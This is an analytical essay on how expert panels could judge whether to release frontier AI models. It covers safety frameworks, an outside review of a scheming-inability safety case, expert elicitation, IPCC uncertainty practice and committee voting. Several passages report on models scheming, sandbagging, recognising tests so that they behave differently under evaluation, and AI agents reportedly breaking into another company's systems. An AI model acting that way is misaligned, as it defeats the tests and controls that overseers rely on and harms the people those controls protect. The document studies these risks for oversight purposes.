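Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, so it now describes what a developer should be able to make a "strong argument" for at each level of capability. At the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. At another level, it must show that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. These are mostly recommendations for the whole industry, not conditions that Anthropic has promised to meet before each release.

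Like drug law, this wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to judge the developer's argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz presumes that Anthropic will judge its own argument and asks whether anyone would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. In a companion essay, he describes the new policy as replacing hard barriers with arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He also accepts that the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, has dangers, because the government could use it as leverage.

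Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. But its policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a full review at other times. Reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments can embarrass the company, but the decision may already have taken effect by then.

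How much outsiders can check also depends on what the company shows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A panel in 2026 therefore has to assume that the company has described its evidence honestly.

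### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case gives reviewers more to check than a bare "strong argument" because the company has to set out each step. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published case in which Google DeepMind claims that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend.

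The argument has two parts. First, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of its own circumstances. Second, tests indicate that Gemini lacks these abilities. If the first part is right, it is enough to show that Gemini lacks one of them.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. They went through it in this order:

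1. Each member read the case alone and listed concerns.
2. The team checked what the case covered, which decision it was meant to support and whether its logic held.
3. They described the system and its surroundings, then worked out ways in which it could cause severe harm.
4. They weighed the test results and looked for counter-examples to the underlying theory.
5. They wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that part of the original did not justify deployment.

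Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the wording of the claim. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use. If a panel voted on this claim, its members might approve different things without realizing it.

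The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide got past ordinary controls. A misaligned model might be able to cause severe harm the same way.

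The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that ordinary oversight can let through a very costly change. Knight Capital's loss is weaker evidence because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents that people noticed quickly, so they don't show that a model could keep doing damage without stealth. But Google DeepMind supported its premise with little more than a short comparison between AI systems and human employees, so one clear counter-example is enough to cast doubt on it.

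Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that matters for a release, which is that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They argue that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision, and that reviewers should also examine the company's processes.

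The review team could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the documents they found missing may exist. They also praised the case as unusually explicit, and this openness made their criticism possible.

The most practical lesson for a panel is to settle the claim before examining the evidence. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing, which would have saved much of the work. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to balance authors who want to show that it is safe. They recommend that a case state what would invalidate it. Stating this is especially important for AI. Gemini was safe because it lacked certain abilities, but some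 of those abilities also make a product more useful, and the developer is working to add them.

Four months of work is more than a panel can do in the week before a launch, so the panel would have to start while the company was still building the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies and that a case cannot rule out unknown risks. Careful reading cannot fix this weakness, and a tidy argument about known risks may make a panel feel safer than it should.

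### Tests that a model may recognise

All four standards use test results, which are weaker evidence when a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. This is because a result supports a claim only if it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, a rule that Barrett's team used to weigh the Gemini tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A safe model is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If a panel put the chance of danger at 20% before the test, a pass should lower it to under 3%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does. It will pass 55% of the time overall, and a pass should lower the panel's estimate only to about 13%.

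If a model shows signs of recognizing that it is being tested, a clean result is less reassuring, because a dangerous model might have produced it too. The signs don't show that the model would behave worse outside the test. Clean results on tests of ability are also less reassuring if a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Test awareness weakens a bad result much less, since a model that helps to design a weapon during a test has shown that it can. Test awareness therefore matters much more if the company must show that its model is safe than if someone else must show that it is dangerous.

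Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also says that once AI systems do much of the safety research, analysts should consider whether key evidence is suspect. A panel can ask how often the model showed signs of recognising a test and whether it behaved differently when it did. The panel can also give more weight to protections that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as limits on what the model can access.

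### Absolute and marginal risk

Even with perfect evidence about a model, a panel would need to know what to compare it with. Comparison is often sensible because, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to quantify, while a comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar view. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model adds to the risk from existing tools.

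The first problem is the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without AI, the models of 2023, its own previous model or whatever its competitors offer today. Only the last baseline lets a company excuse its own carelessness by pointing to another's. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had referred to this baseline in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

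Anthropic has changed its position considerably. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Anthropic now argues that AI safety is a collective-action problem, meaning one that no participant can solve alone. It says the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that this risk may rise if a careful company stops alone, partly because that company loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that a pause in the grey zone would look like a false alarm.

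If every developer reasons this way, none will ever stop, because each will be right that its own pause would not end the race. The argument also assumes that careful companies stay careful, but a company that drops its precautions to keep up with a reckless rival has become less careful, which weakens the case for keeping it in the race. Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. GovAI notes that Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards, but only when they are more effective and no more costly to adopt.

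The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that small increases in risk add up. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each can call its own share minor. The post also argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one company's share of the total could not be tiny. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. If the outcome depends only on the first to succeed, the risk of catastrophe is 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points.

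The commenter's arithmetic is correct but not reassuring. If N developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the last one adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the total risk. With five developers at 1% each, the total is about 4.9%, and the fifth adds 0.96 points, nearly all of its own risk. With five at 50% each, the total is about 97%, and the fifth adds only 3 points. For harms of this kind, the risk a company adds is much smaller than its own risk only when the other developers are already extremely dangerous.

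Misuse can work differently because an attacker may need only one model, so a second dangerous model might add very little risk if one is already available. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this: attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents are different because the number of people who receive harmful medical advice, for example, probably grows with the number who use a poorly protected model.

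Any such comparison also requires knowledge that companies rarely have. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would have had even more trouble judging a competitor's model and safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival. Those conditions would slow the weakening of safeguards across companies, but the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could relax theirs.

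A panel may do best to treat marginal risk as a separate question, to be answered only after it has estimated the absolute risk. Anthropic has already promised to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. Separating the questions would prevent a panel from treating a model as safe just because competitors' models are equally dangerous. It would also suit the panel's expertise, since specialists in biology or computer security may know a great deal about the model but very little about what a rival company will do next year.

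### Who sets the limit and who checks it

How much risk the public should accept is partly a question of values, so expertise alone cannot answer it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford and the OECD, asked experts who should set limits on that risk. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 from government, business, universities and civil society took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

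| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
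| State actors should verify this | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify this | 0.79 |

The experts in the survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also wanted companies to examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They were much less sure about a strict rule against deploying such a system (an average score of exactly zero), mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk.

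These answers are opinions, and they are two years old. Schuett and colleagues drew most of their invitations from the OECD's own network of AI experts, only 116 people finished the survey, and the questions may have implied that thresholds were a good idea. But letting companies set their own limits scored −1.43, and the sample would have to be very skewed to produce that score if experts actually supported the idea. Participants from the private sector were much less keen than the rest on requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, scoring this 0.5 against 1.33.

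The "stakeholder panels" in the survey would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks. Such a panel could set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and a smaller panel of experts could then judge whether a particular model stays within it. This would prevent the company from choosing both the limit and the people who check it.

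## Stating uncertainty without hiding disagreement

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if the experts can tell the decision-maker whether a model exceeds it and how sure they are. Ordinary words convey this poorly, because one panel member may call a risk "low" at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in a million. They can then sign the same sentence while disagreeing about the model. The IPCC has worked on this problem since its first report in 1990, and its experience includes one well-documented failure.

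### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales for stating uncertainty, which the IPCC kept for its Sixth Assessment. The first is confidence, meaning how far readers should trust a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula determines the level, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a level of confidence.

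The second scale is likelihood, which is a probability put into words.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the more precise term. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea.

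Suppose an AI panel is considering the finding that a new model gives people without laboratory training no significant help in making a dangerous virus. It has three pieces of evidence, all invented for this example. The model outscores most virologists on a written test. In a randomised trial, novices who used the model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet. Two specialists spent a week trying to misuse the model and reached different conclusions. The evidence is varied but inconsistent, so the panel rates it medium. Five of the eight members accept the finding because they trust the trial, while three think the trial was too small, so agreement is also medium and the panel reports medium confidence.

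The panel uses the likelihood scale to rate the chance that somebody will use the model to kill more than 1,000 people within a year of its release. Most members put the chance below 1%, which is "exceptionally unlikely" on the scale. But that term covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million. It even includes both the British nuclear industry's limit for unacceptable risks and its limit for broadly acceptable ones. An AI panel would need extra terms for small probabilities or, better, plain numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a numerical range when authors know enough to give one.

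IPCC authors should state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and this panel's confidence is only medium. If the panel followed the IPCC strictly, it would report the state of the evidence and give no probability. That is reasonable in a scientific assessment, but a decision to release a model depends on the probability of disaster whether or not anyone states it. If the experts give no figure, the executives will supply their own.

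Even experts who know the confidence and likelihood scales mix them up. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines, who read the same likelihood term as a wider range of probabilities when it came with medium rather than high confidence. Executives who have never seen the guidance note will probably confuse the scales more, so a panel should print the numbers beside the words every time.

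Some of the IPCC's smaller rules would work for AI unchanged. Authors must give a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the finding. They should consider stating a risk both ways, as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, because the first sounds worse. If one finding depends on another, they should rate their certainty in each separately. For example, a panel might be very sure that a stolen model would help criminals but quite unsure whether anyone could steal it.

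### How the IPCC reaches agreement

A chapter team reads the published research, drafts findings and argues until its members can accept the wording. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), a companion chapter to *Procedures*, notes that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how these teams build a consensus, and describes the discussion as informal and unstructured. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier ones. They suggest, as one possible remedy, that members write down their own assessments before the discussion begins.

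The governments' line-by-line approval of the summary is a different kind of consensus, since many of the people who must agree are diplomats. *Uncertainty* (2022), from the same book, describes the online session of July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the main statement on human influence. The scientists who wrote the summary replied that it was a statement of fact, and the delegates settled on a version that referred to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Saudi Arabia also opposed calling a cause "dominant", saying it wasn't a calibrated term. Germany, by contrast, asked why the scientists had written "virtually certain" about something it considered a plain fact. They explained that natural variation could temporarily hide the effect.

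These exchanges show how delegates can use a fixed vocabulary to cause delay. The vocabulary stops authors from making vague claims, but it also lets a delegate challenge any plain sentence for not using the approved terms. *Uncertainty* describes Saudi Arabia as the most persistent user of this tactic. Still, the authors could explain or defend their wording in front of everyone. A safety panel would have much less protection if a company's lawyers edited its summary in private.

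### The ice that the Fourth Assessment left out

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range covered six emissions scenarios but left out any rapid future increase in how fast glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica slide into the sea. Satellite measurements had already shown some glaciers speeding up, but the ice-sheet models of the time couldn't reproduce the speed-up.

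The report disclosed the omission and added that if the extra flow grew in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres, and that a larger increase could not be ruled out. But most people saw only the headline range, and its upper end was lower than the 88 centimetres in the previous assessment. A reader who compared only those two figures could easily have concluded that the worst case had improved.

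James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, argued that the need for agreement had led experts to discount emerging work on ice sheets because it was still uncertain, a tendency he called "scientific reticence". To illustrate the danger, he calculated that if melting ice added 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade to 2015 and the contribution then doubled every ten years, it would add about 5 metres by 2095 (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres). A straight-line extrapolation could not rule out this doubling, though Hansen could not prove it would happen.

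Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued more generally in *Science* that agreement had become less important to governments than "a full exploration of uncertainty", because the unlikely outcomes at the ends of a distribution can matter most. An engineer who plans for the middle of the range of projected sea levels, for example, will build a much lower sea wall than one who plans for the top.

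The panel did have a defence, since it had no reliable way to put a probability on the missing ice. But that was a reason to widen the range or decline to give an upper end, not to publish a range that omitted the term it understood least. The IPCC handled this better in 2021, when it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. This doesn't vindicate Hansen's 5 metres, but it shows that a consensus report can include an extreme outcome if the panel is willing to attach "low confidence" to something frightening.

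A panel reviewing an AI model could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. If the panel has good tests for help with biological weapons but none for sabotage by the model, it may estimate the first risk, mention the second in a footnote, and report a total that leaves the second out. The panel should state that omission in the same sentence as the total.

### For and against a single voice

The best reason to seek consensus is that it stops decision-makers from choosing the expert whose opinion suits them. If a panel of eight submits eight opinions, executives who want to launch can quote the least cautious one. A finding is harder to dismiss when members who doubt the risks and members who worry about them have all challenged it and then accepted it. Reaching consensus also exposes ordinary mistakes, such as two members using the same word for different things.

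*Scientific Consensus-seeking* cites an experiment that counts against the claim, sometimes made by defenders of consensus, that the same evidence should lead any competent scientist to the same conclusion. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If those teams had sat on a panel and issued a single finding, much of the agreement would have come from the discussion rather than the data.

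A group that must reach consensus may settle too early, to protect its authority, on something that few of its members believe. It may also drop whatever is most contested, which in a risk assessment tends to be the worst outcome. The political scientist David Guston therefore wants scientific bodies to vote openly instead of hiding their disagreements "beneath a cloak of consensus". Others argue that publishing minority views would add to a body's authority by showing that it had listened. IPCC rules permit this, but authors rarely do it.

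One argument for consensus is that campaigners exploit any sign of dissent, as climate contrarians have done for decades. This worry is fair for a report addressed to the whole world, but weaker for a release panel. The panel's main reader is a decision-maker who has a few days to decide and good reason to want to know if two of the eight experts are alarmed.

Agreement is also stronger evidence from some groups than from others. The philosopher Boaz Miller has proposed that a consensus indicates knowledge only if the members share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence converge, and the members are socially diverse. A panel of one company's employees would struggle to meet the last condition.

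### Asking each expert for a number

Structured expert elicitation is an alternative that doesn't require agreement. Methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. A facilitator words the question so precisely that events could later show who was right.
2. Each expert privately writes down a best estimate, a low and a high one, and the reasons.
3. The facilitator shows everyone the full set of estimates, usually without names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
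4. Each expert privately revises the estimates, or leaves them alone.
5. The facilitator pools the final estimates into one and reports the spread as well.

The first private round keeps the most confident speaker from setting the range, and the second lets people change their minds without announcing it. Discussion still matters because an outlier may know something the others do not.

Pooling usually gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which the facilitator knows the answers. For each question, they give a central estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once and would miss five or more times only about once in 600 attempts, so someone who misses five is almost certainly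 overconfident and gets little or no weight. Cooke's test also checks how the true answers fall around the central estimates. Experts get a second score for how narrow their ranges are, because anyone can be right with a range from zero to infinity. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the pooled estimates on the rest. Performance weights gave much narrower ranges than equal weights, but somewhat less accurate ones. On an index combining narrowness and accuracy, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. This is decent evidence, although Cooke, who helped collect it, invented the method.

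Elicitation has since filled the gap in the sea-level projections. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and others published estimates from 22 ice-sheet experts, weighted by Cooke's method. For a world about 5°C warmer, a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 fell within the central 90% of the pooled distribution. The elicitation added no new measurements of the ice, but it gave planners a numerical estimate of the tail, which they had lacked.

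Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions, which are hard to find for AI because nobody has a list of past AI catastrophes with known frequencies. A facilitator could ask members to predict the results of trials that the company has finished but not yet shown them, though someone who predicts test scores well may still know nothing about how terrorists behave. Whoever writes the questions also influences which members get more weight. If a panel does use Cooke's weights, it should publish the equally weighted result as well.

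### How the average can decide the release

How a panel pools its members' estimates can settle the decision. Suppose five members estimate the chance that a release will lead to catastrophic misuse within a year, and their final answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 6% and 10%.

The median of the five answers is 0.8%, the mean is 3.5%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 1.2%. As the earlier calculation showed, if a wrong go would do 99 times as much damage as a wrong no-go, release is the better choice only below 1%. If it would do 49 times as much, the cut-off is 2%.

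| Pooling method | Pooled estimate | Cut-off of 1% | Cut-off of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8% | Go | Go |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | No-go | Go |
| Mean | 3.5% | No-go | No-go |

The three methods also give individual members different amounts of power. If the least worried member moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean drops to 0.47% and the panel would release the model under either cut-off, while the mean hardly changes. A member who answers zero brings the geometric mean to zero, whatever the others answer. The mean is more sensitive to high estimates. If the most worried member moves from 10% to 50%, the mean rises to 11.5%, while the median stays the same in both cases.

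The right way to combine the members' probability estimates depends on why they disagree. If the panel thinks each member is equally likely to have the correct picture of the risk, the mean is the correct probability. Because expected damage rises in proportion to probability, the mean is a sensible default for a catastrophe. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone has the same picture and their estimates are off by random factors, some three times too high and others three times too low. The median is useful when the panel suspects that someone is exaggerating to get their way. A panel should choose the method before it sees any estimates, because afterwards everyone will know which method leads to which decision.

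Real answers about AI are just as lopsided. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

The panel should not give the decision-maker a pooled figure alone. In the example, three members think the risk is below 1% and two think it is at least 6%, so nobody on the panel believes the mean of 3.5%. The company should hold the model back under either cut-off if the two are right, and release it if the three are right. The panel should ask what the two know or assume that the others don't. If another week of testing could answer that question, the testing would be far more useful than arguing about averages.

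### What elicitation has found about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run the largest exercises of this kind. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 people made private forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them over several months. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The medians for human extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.4%.

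The debate did little to close the gap, even though the organisers rewarded people for persuading others. In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to discuss the issue for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An average of the two would be of little use. The medians differ by a factor of more than 150, so a panel's result would depend mainly on how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

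A narrower study from 2025 is closer to what a release panel needs. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell to 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted certain safeguards, including screening orders for synthetic DNA. The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove most of the added risk, and a panel could use such estimates when deciding what to require before a release.

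Most of the same experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but tests showed that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. This error suggests that panel members should see the latest test results before giving any probability, and that estimates become outdated quickly, though it doesn't prove that the experts' risk estimates were also wrong. None of these exercises covered the release of a particular model, and nobody can yet check the forecasts of catastrophe against events.

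### Two international panels on AI

Two international bodies now assess AI somewhat as the IPCC assesses climate change. Neither decides whether to release models, but both have had to write as a single group about a disputed subject.

Under the rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair seeks consensus among advisers nominated by governments. If that fails, the Chair decides, and advisers who still disagree may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. Governments therefore advise on the text but cannot block a sentence, whereas they can in the IPCC's summaries.

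In the interim edition of the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the Chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other contributors stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Reporting the disagreement is more honest than a bland compromise, but readers can't tell from "some" how many experts held that view.

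The edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) has the same difficulty. Its summary lists three plausible paths for progress up to 2030: slowing down, continuing at its present pace or accelerating dramatically. This range is so wide that nobody could disagree with it or base a decision on it. Apparently to address this problem, the edition also draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual in the writing and advisory groups, so readers know who contributed but not what each contributor believes.

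The UN General Assembly set up the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" of its 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. An earlier proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had recommended seeking consensus, falling back on a two-thirds majority, and publishing notes of dissent. Those notes would have shown readers which points some members rejected.

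In a United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the UN panel with Bengio, calls the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Hansen and Oppenheimer made the same complaint about the effect of consensus on the sea-level range, but Ressa's comes from a chair and accompanies the report. A decision-maker who hears it knows to ask what further concerns the panel had. The report, which the members wrote in about six weeks, cannot fully answer that question.

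At the same briefing, Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to keep science and policy apart. UN members discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, and the panel makes no recommendations. But the panel's wording can still be political without diplomats involved. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's agreed definition of AI obscures who is accountable because it doesn't mention the people who develop and train it.

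The two bodies are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Agreement between their reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is at its best when it states what it cannot conclude. In September it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Release panels could use the same wording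 for any danger that their tests cannot measure.

In July the panel had also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the use of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. The members agreed that AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but found the extent of the risk "poorly understood". The UN panel can wait until its next report to revisit the question, but a release panel that reaches the same conclusion about a finished model still has to advise the company whether to release it.

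## Discussing the evidence and casting votes

A release panel has to decide by a deadline, so its members must share what they know and then vote, often in a single meeting. They can waste knowledge in both steps. Members spend much of a discussion on what they all already know, and if they vote one after another, later voters tend to copy earlier ones.

### What discussions leave out

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every student read everything about all three, more than 80% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, but the students could have assembled the same full information by pooling what they knew. Fewer than 20% of these groups chose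 correctly. Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when the evidence as a whole favours one option but the part each member holds favours another.

A release panel could easily favour release even when its members' combined evidence points the other way. Suppose four members all know of the same three reassuring test results, and each also knows of one worrying result that the others have not seen. If the results are equally important, each member weighs three reassuring results against one worrying one and favours release. But together the panel has four worrying results and only three reassuring ones.

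Discussion doesn't reliably bring out evidence that only one member knows, partly because fewer people can mention it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any result they know, there is a 76% chance that somebody will mention a result they all know (1 − 0.7^4), but only a 30% chance that a result known to one member will come up. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA committees published in *Management Science*, reviews earlier research that also points to social reasons. People who repeat familiar facts confirm one another's competence, while a member who raises an unfamiliar fact has to explain its context and risks looking foolish in front of other experts.

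In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups whose information was divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups. The effect may be smaller in a real panel, which has briefing documents and more at stake, because most of these experiments are short and artificial. But the experimenters gave group members all the facts they needed between them, which a release panel cannot assume it has.

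### How early votes sway later ones

In 1999 an FDA committee considered the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The chair went round the table for votes, and the member who had to start said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Newham and Midjord (2021) use this remark in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* to introduce herding, in which people set aside their own judgement because of what others have already chosen.

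Herding can happen even if everyone is sensible. Suppose eleven members each have an 80% chance of reaching the right view alone, which is close to Newham and Midjord's estimate for FDA committees, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote simultaneously, the majority will be wrong about 1% of the time. Suppose instead that they vote in turn and treat earlier votes as evidence. If the first two both vote "go", a third member who privately favours "no-go" sees two opinions against one and votes "go" as well. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their votes add no information. The majority will now be wrong about 6% of the time, because two early mistakes can decide the result.

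The FDA cited this theory when it told its committees to stop voting in turn, and added that a passionate audience might make the problem worse. Until the committees switched on 1 August 2007, each member announced a vote and usually commented on it before the next member spoke. Since then, members have all voted at once, at first sometimes by raising hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the count. The guidance also asks chairs to draw out the views of every member, including non-voting members, before the vote, and to allow no discussion of what the question means once voting has begun.

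### What changed after 2007

The *Management Science* researchers used this switch as a natural experiment, comparing transcripts of meetings held before and after it. The 563 meetings took place from 1999 to 2016 and included 1,091 votes on drugs and medical devices. The researchers adjusted for differences in the products, question wording, meeting length, and members' backgrounds and financial conflicts. Every committee switched on the same day, so the study has no control group that kept voting in turn.

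Unanimous votes fell from nearly 45% of the total to about 26%. After the adjustments, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%, but still statistically significant.

Discussions also changed after the switch. To measure how much ground each meeting covered, the researchers used software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how spread out the words spoken at each meeting were. The spread increased significantly, by an average of about 3.3% in each dimension. This measure is crude, since wandering off the subject also increases the spread. But other changes also suggested broader discussion. Members put more of their questions to a colleague by name (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared the speaking time more equally.

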